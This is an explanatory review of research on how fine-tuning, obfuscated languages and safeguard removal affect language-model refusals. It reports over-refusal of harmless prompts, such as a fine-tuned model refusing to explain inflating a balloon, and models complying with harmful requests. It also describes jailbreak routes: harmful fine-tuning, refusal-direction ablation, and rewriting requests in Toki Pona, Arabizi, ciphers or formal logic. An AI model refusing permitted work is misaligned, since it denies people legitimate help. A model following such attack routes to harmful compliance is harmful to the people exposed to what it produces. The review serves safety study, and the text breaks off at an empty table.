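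The original model's scores at the template's last token were poor at predicting which requests a fine-tuned version would help with (AUROC 0.45 to 0.68), while the fine-tuned version's own scores there predicted them much better (0.70 to 0.96). So although the email request had a fairly low score before fine-tuning, the requests that fine-tuned models helped with were not, in general, just those that were already borderline.

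Most of the drift also came early. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, retention had dropped to 0.50 by step 25 of 200, and it finished at 0.45. At step 25, harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. One would expect this order if the weaker signal caused the weaker refusals, but some other change could have caused both, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim.

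A developer could use retention to rank fine-tuned versions of one model without generating any answers, but not to compare different models. Versions of Qwen3 32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 of the separation, and their harmful compliance rose by 11 to 20 points. Some versions of Gemma 3 12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50, yet their harmful compliance rose by at most 8 points.

### Could the probe be reading something else?

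The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and the harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca, so a probe might separate them by length or style rather than by harmfulness. Cao and colleagues tested for this by varying the probe and the requests. The table shows median retention.

| Check | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal kept |
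|---|---|---|---|
| Main frozen probe | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe refitted to each model | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Requests matched for length | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Safe and unsafe XSTest prompts | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe for length instead of harm | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Refitting the probe recovered part of the loss at the template's last token, so some of the information there had only changed form. Some was harder to recover with any linear probe.

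The length probe in the last row measures how much fine-tuning disturbs a property unrelated to harm. It also lost separation at the template's last token, which is unsurprising because fine-tuning trains the model to produce answers, and the model computes the first word of its answer there. The harm signal held up better than the length signal where refusal survived and worse where refusal weakened. General disturbance therefore explains some of the drift but not its close link with refusal.

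The evidence that recognition survives was weakest for requests from other sources. The researchers took harmful requests from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench and ordinary ones from two collections that the probes had not been trained on. Even in the original models, the AUROC at the request's last token was only 0.83 to 0.96, so the nearly perfect figures in the main test partly reflect differences between the collections. In the models with weakened refusal, retention at that token fell to 0.84 and the AUROC dropped by up to 0.07. Some recognition may therefore have been lost, though far less than at the template's last token.

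The probe's threshold also transferred badly. At the request's last token, it flagged only 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests in the models before fine-tuning. At the template's last token, it flagged 97% to 99% of them, but also 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful. The earlier reading was more closely related to what a request asked for, and the later one to whether the model would refuse it. A company using either reading as an alarm would have to set a new threshold for its own traffic.

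### After training on harmful examples

Fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with compliant answers directly trains a model to change how it responds to harmful requests, which ordinary data does not. This makes it a harder test of whether the model still recognizes harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged after such training.

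In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on six chat models. LoRA training on 100 harmful examples reduced the models' refusal rates on AdvBench from above 90% to almost zero. But frozen probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995, depending on the model, layer and run.

The original threshold was much less reliable. In 49 of 72 measurements, it classified at most 60% of prompts correctly. Suppose harmful prompts score 10 on average, harmless ones score 0, and the threshold is 5. If training lowers every score by 6, the AUROC doesn't change because harmful prompts still score higher, but a typical harmful prompt now scores 4 and is classified as harmless. A monitor that relied on the old threshold could therefore fail even if the scores still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones as well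 as before.

Lee and colleagues also report two results that limit what the surviving distinction shows. A classifier that used only how often each word appeared in a prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.84, so part of what separates the two groups is vocabulary. Base models with no safety training separated the same prompts almost as well as their chat versions (AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976). The distinction seems to come mainly from pretraining, and a brief fine-tune leaves most of what a model learned in pretraining intact. A high frozen-probe score is therefore good evidence against forgetting, but it doesn't show that anything specific to safety training survived.

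Another of their experiments separates recognition from refusal more directly. They fine-tuned only the last 14 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, leaving the first 18 unchanged. For any request, the hidden states through layer 18 were therefore identical to the original model's, including any information about harm. Refusals still fell to between 0% and 1%. The later layers received the same information as before but no longer turned it into a refusal.

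Protecting early layers did change what the models wrote. Across the six models, the share of answers that a safety classifier rated safe even though they contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. Two-thirds of these answers included an explicit legal or ethical warning. A refusal rate near zero therefore doesn't show whether a model warns the user or simply complies.

### Three kinds of harmful model

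Kabir and Tiganj asked models directly about the requests instead of probing their hidden states. They made three harmful versions each of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One came from supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, one from reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and one from removing the refusal direction. GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. The original Qwen model scored 1.04 on AdvBench, and all six harmful versions scored about 4.6 to 5.

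An evaluator who saw only these scores would consider the versions interchangeable. To look for differences, Kabir and Tiganj had each model complete a self-audit. The model rated how far a harmful request broke safety policy, how firmly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. It replied with a letter that stood for a number. Kabir and Tiganj took the rating from the probabilities the model gave to the possible letters, so a badly formatted reply couldn't affect it.

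The versions trained by reinforcement learning rated requests much as the original models did. They wrote harmful answers when asked but, in a separate prompt, rated the same requests as ones to refuse. Ratings fell sharply in the versions trained on harmful answers. Removing the refusal direction left Llama's ratings almost unchanged and lowered Qwen's somewhat.

Internal measurements supported the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning mainly changed the later layers, while training on harmful answers altered hidden states throughout the model. When the researchers restored the refusal direction to its original strength, refusals largely returned in the versions that had lost only that direction, partly returned after reinforcement learning, and hardly returned at all after training on harmful answers.

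Kabir and Tiganj used the self-audit only on harmful requests, so a model that rated every request as dangerous would get a perfect result. Orgad and colleagues found something close to this in Llama 3.1 8B. After losing parameters linked to refusal, the model still called 99% of harmful requests harmful, but it also called many harmless ones harmful. Ratings of harmless requests would show whether the models trained by reinforcement learning could still tell the difference.

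### Reminding a model about safety

If a model still recognises harm, a reminder might be enough to make it act on that recognition. Kabir and Tiganj added an instruction to consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. The table gives average harm scores on AdvBench.

| How the model became harmful | Qwen, no reminder | Qwen, with reminder | Llama, no reminder | Llama, with reminder |
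|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 4.99 | 1.53 | 4.98 | 2.56 |
| Training on harmful answers | 4.54 | 4.29 | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The reminder brought Qwen most of the way back to its original behaviour after reinforcement learning, but made almost no difference after training on harmful answers. Models without the refusal direction fell in between, with a larger drop for Llama than for Qwen.

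Kabir and Tiganj describe this as reflection, but the prompt told the models to output only their final answer, so they wrote no reflection down. The prompt also mentioned refusing, which may have led the models to refuse without assessing the request. AdvBench contains no harmless requests, so the test can't rule out that a model would refuse anything once it saw the reminder. The contrast between the two kinds of training is still informative, because models trained both ways saw the same reminder and only those trained one way could still respond to it.

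A reminder to refuse also lowered attack success rates in fine-tuned models that take spoken input. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three such models on harmless spoken questions and answers. Training on the quarter of the examples whose transcripts were most similar to harmful requests raised Kimi-Audio's attack success rate from 4.6% to 87.1%, while training on a random quarter raised it only to 5.4%. They then added a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests to one damaged version of each of the three models. Attack success rates on AdvBench, which had ranged from 24% to 66%, fell below 1%.

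Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detected harm but had stopped refusing. Their main argument is that fine-tuning didn't change the audio encoder, which turns sound into input for the language model. The spoken words therefore arrived in the same form as before, but the language model may no longer have recognised them as harmful, and the researchers didn't fit a probe for harm. The effect of the system prompt is better evidence, though the same reservation about harmless requests applies.

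The measured refusal signal fell sharply. In Audio Flamingo 3, its strength in a late layer dropped from about 186 to 8 when the attack success rate reached 32%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it dropped from about 310 to 37, although the attack success rate was only 9.4%. The Qwen2.5-Omni measurement is shaky because the original model had complied with only one of the 520 requests used to find the refusal direction, so one side of the comparison was a single example.

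Roh and colleagues also say that fine-tuning overwrites both detection and refusal in text models, in contrast to audio models. Cao and colleagues' results contradict this for ordinary fine-tuning, since none of their 138 text models lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests at the request's last token.

### Lost recognition or lost ability?

The models that failed the self-audit had also become much worse at other tasks. The table shows some of Kabir and Tiganj's results. GSM8K tests grade-school maths, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge.

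| Model and test | Original | Reinforcement learning | Refusal direction removed | Trained on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 71.3 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, IFEval | 68.9 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen, PIQA | 74.0 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 84.6 | 81.5 | 84.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama, IFEval | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 23.6 |
| Llama, PIQA | 78.8 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 68.9 |

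A model that can no longer solve simple arithmetic problems or follow formatting instructions may well fail to rate requests on a ten-point scale, even if it still recognises harm. Reading the rating from the model's output probabilities prevents formatting errors but doesn't help if the model can no longer follow the question. If the rating is an average weighted by those probabilities, a model that chose ratings at random would score 5.5 out of 10, which would look like a large loss of concern about harm.

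Both models kept most of their everyday physical knowledge, so they hadn't stopped working altogether. But they did much worse on ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful statements, where Qwen fell from 83.4 to 58.7 and Llama from 84.9 to 43.2. They may have lost some specific ability to recognise harm, or the drop could be another effect of losing the ability to follow a question.

To help distinguish these explanations, the researchers could have asked the same models to rate something unrelated to safety, such as how formal a request was, on the same scale. If only the harm ratings collapsed, the loss would be specific to harm rather than a problem with rating in general.

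A loss of ability can look like a change in safety in a judge model's labels, as it can in the self-audit. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on tasks that included multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of the resulting models answered harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these answers unsafe, even though a single letter doesn't help an attacker. For Qwen3 4B, measured harmfulness tended to rise as the answers became less coherent.

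Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing fine-tuning settings by how well the model performs its intended task, then measuring safety. By that standard, the Kabir and Tiganj models trained on harmful answers are an extreme case. No company would deploy a maths tutor whose GSM8K score had fallen from 71 to 9. An attacker who wanted only harmful text might accept that loss, although the damaged model might also give worse help.

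### Comparing the probe with the self-audit

The results of Cao and colleagues don't directly conflict with those of Kabir and Tiganj because the two studies used different training. One study trained on harmless data and left the models usable, while in the other, the version that lost the self-audit was trained on harmful answers and severely damaged. The models in Lee and colleagues' study also learned from harmful answers and almost never refused, yet the probes still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Harmful examples alone therefore don't erase the distinction, and the severity of the training probably matters more.

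The studies also measured different things. A frozen probe reads the model's hidden states, not its answers, so it can find a harm signal even in a model that no longer understands questions, always outputs "no" or refuses to discuss the subject. But it shows only that the hidden states contain the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, not that the model can use it.

A self-audit tests whether the model can use the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in an answer. To pass, the model has to understand the request, judge how harmful it is, understand the rating question and give a rating that matches its judgement. Passing is therefore stronger evidence of recognition than a good probe result, as long as the model also gives harmless requests low ratings. Failing is weaker evidence that the model has lost recognition, because a problem at any of these steps lowers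 the score.

| Frozen probe | Self-audit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Separates requests | Separates requests | The model recognises harm and can report it |
| Separates requests | Fails | The information is present, but the model can't use it or can't do the rating task |
| Fails | Separates requests | Training has rearranged the information |
| Fails | Fails | Recognition may be gone, or the model may be broadly damaged |

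Neither study ran both tests on the same models. Running a probe on the Kabir and Tiganj models trained on harmful answers would show whether they belong in the second row or the fourth. The second row is more likely if Lee and colleagues' findings apply to these models, but training severe enough to ruin arithmetic could have damaged the harm signal too.

Through reinforcement learning, the models learned to comply with harmful requests. The self-audit was a different task, in a format where training hadn't rewarded harmful answers. The models' good ratings show that they could still recognize harm in that task, but not whether they used that recognition while writing harmful answers.

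### Reasoning models

A reasoning model's written thoughts could give more direct evidence of harm recognition. If the model wrote that a request was meant to hurt someone and then helped, a tester could see both recognition and compliance, whereas a refusal rate based on the final answer would record only the compliance. But written reasoning is an imperfect record of why a model acts, and Ri and colleagues found that the eventual decision can often be predicted from the first token of the reasoning.

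Cao and colleagues repeated their experiment on one reasoning model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Before further fine-tuning, it completed its reasoning for 249 of 288 harmful requests, and its final answers complied with 44%. After training on the general and programming instructions, it almost stopped reasoning, with completed reasoning in at most 50 of 676 test answers. A change in its refusal rate could therefore come from weaker safety, the missing reasoning or both, so the researchers left this model out of their conclusions about behaviour.

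The probes don't depend on what the model writes, and they showed the same pattern as before. At the request's last token, the 15 fine-tuned versions kept 1.01 to 1.04 times the original separation. At the template's last token, where this model begins to reason, they kept 0.60 to 0.70 times the original after the general and programming instructions, 0.80 to 0.89 after GSM8K and 0.97 to 1.03 after MedQA. Fine-tuning had weakened the signal before the first word of reasoning, so a model that still reasoned would have started from a changed state.

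Training on examples that contain reasoning might protect a model. When Roh and colleagues fine-tuned two audio models on such data, the models' attack success rates on AdvBench rose by no more than about one percentage point. In one response, a model began to answer a request for explicit sexual content, then decided partway through its reasoning to avoid explicit descriptions. Roh and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model correct itself after it notices the harm. But some of their datasets without reasoning did equally little damage. Multiple-choice questions, for example, raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rate from 0.2% to at most 1.5% and slightly lowered Audio Flamingo 3's. The type of data may therefore explain the low rates as much as any recognition of harm in the reasoning does.

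## Harmless answers from models that did not understand the request

A model can't recognise the harm in a request it doesn't understand. The fine-tuning experiments mostly used plain requests, which the models could read. When a request is in an unfamiliar language or script, a model may translate it, write about something else or produce nonsense. Depending on the judge, any of these answers may count as safe or as a successful attack.

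### Measuring task recovery alongside harm

Jiang and colleagues tested six models on 105 harmful tasks adapted from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. They presented each task in plain English and in six forms that obscure its purpose: Zulu, Yoruba, Toki Pona (a constructed language with a very small vocabulary), a cipher, formal logic, and pictures made of text characters. A judge model recorded whether each answer identified the task, whether it responded to that task or to something else, and how much harmful help it gave. From these labels they calculated the operative understanding rate (UR), the share of answers that identify the task and respond to it, and the attack success rate (ASR), here the share that give at least partial harmful help.

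If UR is high and ASR is low, the model usually understood the task and withheld help. If both are low, the model may have missed the request. If both are high, it understood the task and helped anyway. Harmful help without recovery occurred in only 17 of 6,300 answers.

Dividing ASR by UR therefore gives roughly the share of recovered tasks that a model helped with. The table does this for GPT-4o.

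| Form of the request | UR | ASR | ASR / UR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Cipher | 96.2% | 2.9% | 3% |
| Toki Pona | 15.2% | 2.9% | 19% |
| Zulu | 50.5% | 3.8% | 8% |
| Text pictures | 46.7% | 5.7% | 12% |
| Yoruba | 41.0% | 12.4% | 30% |
| Formal logic | 94.3% | 52.4% | 56% |

GPT-4o gave three harmful answers each in the cipher and in Toki Pona, so its ASR was 2.9% for both. But it recovered 101 of the tasks in the cipher and only 16 in Toki Pona. The cipher result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o withholds help with tasks it understands, while the Toki Pona result is almost no evidence of that.

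The 19% for Toki Pona is uncertain because it rests on three answers out of 16, and the scoring probably inflates it. A refusal in Toki Pona counted towards UR only if it named the task, so the recovered group leaves out any stock refusal from a model that had understood the request.

Comparing the models also suggests that the ASR in Toki Pona partly measured reading ability. The six models rank in the same order on both rates. GPT-4o is lowest, and Gemini 3 Flash is highest, with a UR of 72.4% and an ASR of 56.2%. GPT-4o might well have looked less safe if it had read Toki Pona better.

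Failure to understand the request can't explain the results for formal logic. DeepSeek V3.2 had a UR of 87.6% and an ASR of 56.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash had 88.6% and 49.5%. These models usually worked out the task and often helped with it. A model can identify a task and respond to it without any sign of concern, so UR doesn't show whether the model also recognised that the task was harmful.

Jiang and colleagues translated the Toki Pona prompts back into English in three versions that differed in clarity but not in content. The first kept most of the ambiguity, and the third was a natural request. None restored details that the Toki Pona wording had lost. UR rose between the first and third versions in all six models, by 15 to 41 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.5, for example, it rose from 52.4% to 93.3%. ASR followed no common pattern, so clearer requests didn't consistently make the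 models more or less harmful.

### How far to trust the understanding rate

The near-perfect UR in plain English depends on a scoring rule that treats a stock refusal to a clear English request as a sign that the model understood it. A model that refuses because of one alarming word, like Model B in the earlier two-model example, would get full credit. For Toki Pona, Zulu and Yoruba, the rules require evidence of understanding in the refusal itself. This difference may explain some of the drop from English to those languages. It may also explain some of the rise across the three English versions, since understanding is assumed only for clear requests.

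The scoring method can greatly change the share of answers counted as recognising the task. Jiang and colleagues judged GPT-4o's Zulu answers directly and found that 51.4% recognised the task. They then machine-translated the same answers into English and applied the English rules, and the figure rose to 96.2%. The same procedure lowered Qwen3-Max's figure from 81.9% to 60.0%, so the error can go in either direction.

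People found the judgement hard as well. Two of the researchers independently labelled the Toki Pona answers, and their kappa for UR was between 0.29 and 0.63, depending on the model. For Gemini 3 Flash, the judge's UR was 72.4%, while the two researchers' figures were 41.9% and 44.8%. The main contrast for GPT-4o, between Toki Pona and the cipher, looks more reliable. Even if every answer that either researcher accepted counts as recovered, its UR in Toki Pona is 26.7%, far below the 96.2% for the cipher, although nobody double-checked the cipher answers.

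Both Claude models returned only blocked or empty output for the cipher. Jiang and colleagues keep such outputs in the denominator, count them as neither recovered nor harmful, and report their share separately. Without that share, a UR and an ASR of zero would look as if the models had completely failed to understand the requests, when there was no answer to assess.

Partial blocking is easier to miss. With formal logic, 40.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs were blocked or empty, its UR was 58.1% and its ASR was 18.1%. Among the 63 remaining answers, UR was 97% (61 recovered the task) and ASR was 30% (19 gave harmful help). The 18.1% ASR describes what an attacker gets from the whole service, while the 30% ASR is closer to how the model behaves when it answers.

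### Testing comprehension without an answer

UR depends on what a model writes, so a model gets no credit for understanding a request if it writes about something else. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) measured comprehension without giving the model a chance to refuse or comply.

The study tested ten open models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters on 200 harmful AdvBench requests. Each request appeared in Arabic script and Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters), in Hindi's own script and a standard Latin transliteration, and in ordinary English and Leetspeak (which uses digits for some letters). Refusals fell sharply in Arabizi, transliterated Hindi and Leetspeak. For example, Llama 3.1 8B refused 91% of the requests in Arabic script but 11.5% in Arabizi.

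In the main comprehension test, the model was given a rewritten request and had to choose its meaning from four options. Bin Safi read the choice from the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the model didn't have to write anything. The wrong options were other requests with similar words and lengths. Small models tend to favour particular letters, so each question appeared four times, with the correct option in a different position each time. Bin Safi also tested whether each model could pick out an exact copy of the text it was given, and discarded the 6 of 18 combinations of model and script that failed.

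Qwen3-4B chose the correct meaning of Arabizi requests in 78.5% of trials, where guessing would give 25%. It refused 5% of requests in Arabizi, compared with 94% in Arabic script. The Arabizi text therefore can't have been completely unintelligible to the model, despite the low refusal rate.

The 78.5% comes from only 50 requests. The options were in Arabic script, so a model might match some of them by sound without knowing what they mean. With the options in English, Qwen3-4B's score fell to 56.5%, which is still more than twice the score for guessing and far above the 4% of the same requests that it refused or answered on topic. The test covers only task recovery. The wrong options were also harmful requests, so a model could choose correctly without noticing any harm.

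Bin Safi then sorted all 12,000 answers into four kinds. The table gives the average across the ten models.

| Form of the request | Refused | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Arabizi | 25.4% | 64.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Hindi script | 92.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 31.8% | 57.5% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| English | 98.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
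| Leetspeak | 47.8% | 51.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Counting every answer without a refusal as a successful attack would give an attack success rate (ASR) of about 75% for Arabizi. But only 5.0% of the answers were on topic, slightly fewer than in Arabic script. Most of the drop in refusals came from off-topic answers.

Even on-topic answers were seldom dangerous. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in 116 of the 12,000 answers (1.0%), and in at most 4.5% of answers for any combination of model and rewritten form. The answers stopped after 96 tokens, which might have cut off harmful details, but the share was only 1.5% in a smaller test with 256 tokens.

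### Failed understanding or unused understanding?

Bin Safi proposes that the models can recover the meaning of a rewritten request when a question calls for it but fail to do so while answering normally. Researchers have usually explained these lost refusals by saying that safety training is tied to a script or that the model can't read the rewritten text at all. If safety training were tied to a script, the models should have read the requests and given harmful help, which they almost never did. Most also easily passed the comprehension test, which they should have failed if they couldn't read the text.

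To test this, Bin Safi asked five models to rewrite each request in its ordinary script, then sent each model its own rewritten version as the request. Refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and script. The table shows four of the combinations, with 50 requests in each. Similarity measures how closely the model's rewriting matches the correct text, character by character, and 1 is a perfect match.

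| Model and form | Refused, rewritten request | Refused, after decoding | Refused, ordinary script | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, Hindi in Latin letters | 34% | 86% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B, Hindi in Latin letters | 14% | 44% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arabizi | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Leetspeak | 74% | 42% | 98% | 0.54 |

The first row fits Bin Safi's explanation well. Instructing Gemma 3 4B to decode the requests first, without outside help with their meaning, restored most of its refusals. The model evidently could read these requests but didn't use that ability when it answered them directly.

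The study's most striking example, Qwen3-4B in Arabizi, fits less well. When the model decoded the requests first, its refusals fell from three to none, and its decoded text was often wrong. According to Bin Safi, a model that decodes a harmful word as a harmless phrase then answers the harmless version. Choosing the right meaning from four options is also easier than reading a request unaided, because recognising a few words may be enough. So Qwen3-4B probably understood Arabizi well enough to choose between meanings but not well enough to know what it was being asked to do.

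Partial reading doesn't fully explain the low refusal rates either. Qwen3-4B decoded the transliterated Hindi much more accurately, but it refused only about half as often as it did in Hindi script. Across the models that passed the format check, the models refused only 18% of the requests whose meaning they had chosen correctly, and 8% of the others.

Differences between the ten models suggest that reading ability is the main factor in how they respond to Arabizi. Models that gave relevant answers to harmless Arabizi requests more often also refused harmful ones more often, with a correlation of 0.96. Gemma 3 27B refused 74% of the harmful Arabizi requests, the most of any model, but it also gave specific harmful content most often, in 4.0% of answers. A model that reads a script better is more able both to refuse a harmful request and to help with it. The study didn't include frontier models,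 so its low rates of harm may not hold for them.

The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If the model can't read the request, more refusal examples in the same script would do little, and it needs better reading ability or a decoding step. Better safety training is the repair for a model that reads the request well and still helps.

### When a small model looks safer in another language

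A model can also seem safer because it fails to understand harmful requests. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests along with the address of a web page that would help with them. The models could open the page with a tool before answering.

In one experiment, the page was in another language and the model had to answer in that language. The researchers took 200 Chinese or Hindi answers that a judge had labelled harmless, from four open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, and used a language model to sort them. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% either cited the language as the reason for not helping or were unusable, and the rest contained something that looked harmful despite the label.

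Some of the apparent failures may have been deliberate, since a model can withhold help by staying vague. Leaving out vague, general answers reduces the 51.5% to 34.5%. No person checked the labels, so these shares are approximate, but the contrast with other models is large. Depending on the language, genuine refusals made up 70% to 91% of the harmless answers from the two larger open models and four commercial ones.

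The researchers also translated the requests. In the smaller models, the share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Refusals stayed at about 25% of all answers, while failures to produce a usable answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the drop in harmful answers may not reflect greater caution.

In a separate test, Nawal and colleagues asked the models to summarise the goal of each request in English. The smaller models could do this for 99.2% of the English requests but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the other four languages. The researchers then split the harmful answers by whether the model had passed this test, leaving out requests for copyrighted text. When the smaller models understood the request, the harmful share was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages. When they didn't, it fell from 63.8% in English to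 53.7% in the other languages, so the apparent gain in safety came from requests they hadn't understood. The commercial models understood far more of the translated requests, and their share of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the other languages.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can also misread a harmless request as harmful. In an example from *Refuse without Refusal*, a fine-tuned model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, on the grounds that it might cause damage. Over-refusal benchmarks collect harmless requests that sound dangerous, like this one.

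XSTest has 250 safe prompts, written by hand, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. As *Safety for Whom?* (2026) explains, the over-refusal rate uses only the first group:

over-refusal rate = (safe prompts refused) / 250

OR-Bench is much larger. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes it as 80,000 harmless prompts that seem toxic, in ten categories. Most studies use its hard subset of 1,319 prompts.

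For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Jordan sent both sets, along with the harmful requests from StrongREJECT, to six commercial models in August 2026. A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models agreed that it was one.

| Model | XSTest, safe prompts refused | OR-Bench hard subset refused | StrongREJECT, harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
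| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 94.9% |

XSTest no longer separates these models because all of them answer nearly every safe prompt. On the harder set, their refusal rates differ by a factor of five. Haiku 4.5 has the highest refusal rate for harmful requests, but it also refuses a third of the harmless ones, so some of its apparent safety may come from refusing whatever sounds dangerous. Gemini 3 Flash refuses almost as many harmful requests and far fewer harmless ones, which is better evidence that it can tell them apart.

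The table leaves out requests that the provider's own filter stopped. For Opus 5, the filter blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts, so a user would have seen 23.6% of them fail. About three-quarters of those failures came from the filter, a separate classifier, so they don't show how Opus 5 itself interpreted the prompts. The filter also blocked 16.3% of the harmful requests, and those blocks don't show how Opus 5 interpreted them either.

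Over-refusal also varies by subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests biological research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of requests in the harmless group, though that group has only 12 prompts, each sent five times. DeepSeek R1 refused nothing in the whole set, including the riskier prompts. Opus 4.7 may have misclassified the harmless prompts as harmful, or its developer may have wanted it to avoid the subject even if that meant refusing legitimate work. The refusal rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

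### How much depends on single words

The alarming words in these benchmarks might trigger refusals by themselves, though one test suggests they matter little when a request really is harmful. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) compared AdvBench requests that contained alarming words with others that didn't. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, refused 66% of the requests with alarming words and 59% of those without.

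Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect. Besides adding words to prompts, they replaced the word naming the harm in a harmful request with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 percentage points across eight models. This is a more direct test than Kwon's, which compared groups of different requests rather than two versions of the same one.

The two results are also compatible. With 120 requests in each of Kwon's groups, a gap of 7 points could reflect anything from no effect to a real difference of nearly 20 points. In both studies, most refusals remained without the alarming word, so the models must also have been responding to other parts of the request. Wording cannot always be separated from meaning, either. For a quarter of the harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues found no harmless-sounding word that kept the sense.

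A model that seems to be reacting to an alarming word may also have misread the task. Zhang and colleagues added some of the most alarming words to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B had almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words. In 98.6% of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. It seems to have misread the prompt as a more worrying request, although it may have refused first and then cited the word as a reason.

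Safety training can also turn harmless phrases into refusal triggers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to legally get documents out of an office filing cabinet. Such phrases resemble what is left of a harmful training request after the harmful part is removed. When the researchers reworded the phrases to be less like the training requests, the models refused them less often.

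The form of the example refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* compares base models trained on two versions of the same safety data. In one version, each answer opened with a stock refusal and then explained what was wrong with the request. The other version kept only the explanation. When trained without the stock refusals, Llama 3.1 8B answered 71% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 39%, and still complied with only 2% of AdvBench requests.

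The content of the explanations also mattered. In another comparison, the model answered 80% of the safe prompts after training on explanations that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting, and 66% after training on explanations that referred only to "this kind of behavior". A model has to identify what the user asked for in order to write a specific explanation, which may be why it learned to rely less on alarming words. However, the specific explanations also led the model to comply with slightly more harmful requests in a second set, 5% compared with 2% for the general ones.

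## Harmful knowledge that remains behind a refusal

Two models that refuse every question about nerve agents can differ greatly in harmful knowledge, because a refusal isn't evidence of what knowledge a model contains. The difference matters if someone removes the refusals, which anyone with a copy of a model's weights can try to do.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested models as released and again after removing their safeguards by further training or editing. They define two quantities:

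effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a knowledge test × compliance rate

safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

The compliance rate is the share of dangerous questions that a model answers, according to a StrongREJECT judge. The accuracy comes from separate multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts. As in the self-audits, the researchers read each answer from the model's probabilities for the answer letters, so refusals didn't affect the accuracy.

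Suppose Models C and D both refuse 98% of dangerous requests and comply with the rest. Removing their safeguards raises compliance to 90% in both.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate as released | 98% | 98% |
| Accuracy on the knowledge test | 30% | 85% |
| Capability with safeguards | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| Capability without safeguards | 0.270 | 0.765 |
| Safety gap | 0.264 | 0.748 |

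Even Model C's gap comes mostly from guessing, because random guessing would get 25% of four-option questions right. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing scores zero changes the gaps to 0.06 and 0.70. The toolkit uses raw accuracy, so its figures make models with little knowledge look more dangerous than they are.

The next table gives the biology results for the Llama 3 family, with safeguards removed by further training. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

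| Model size | Accuracy | Complied, as released | Complied, safeguards removed | Capability without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
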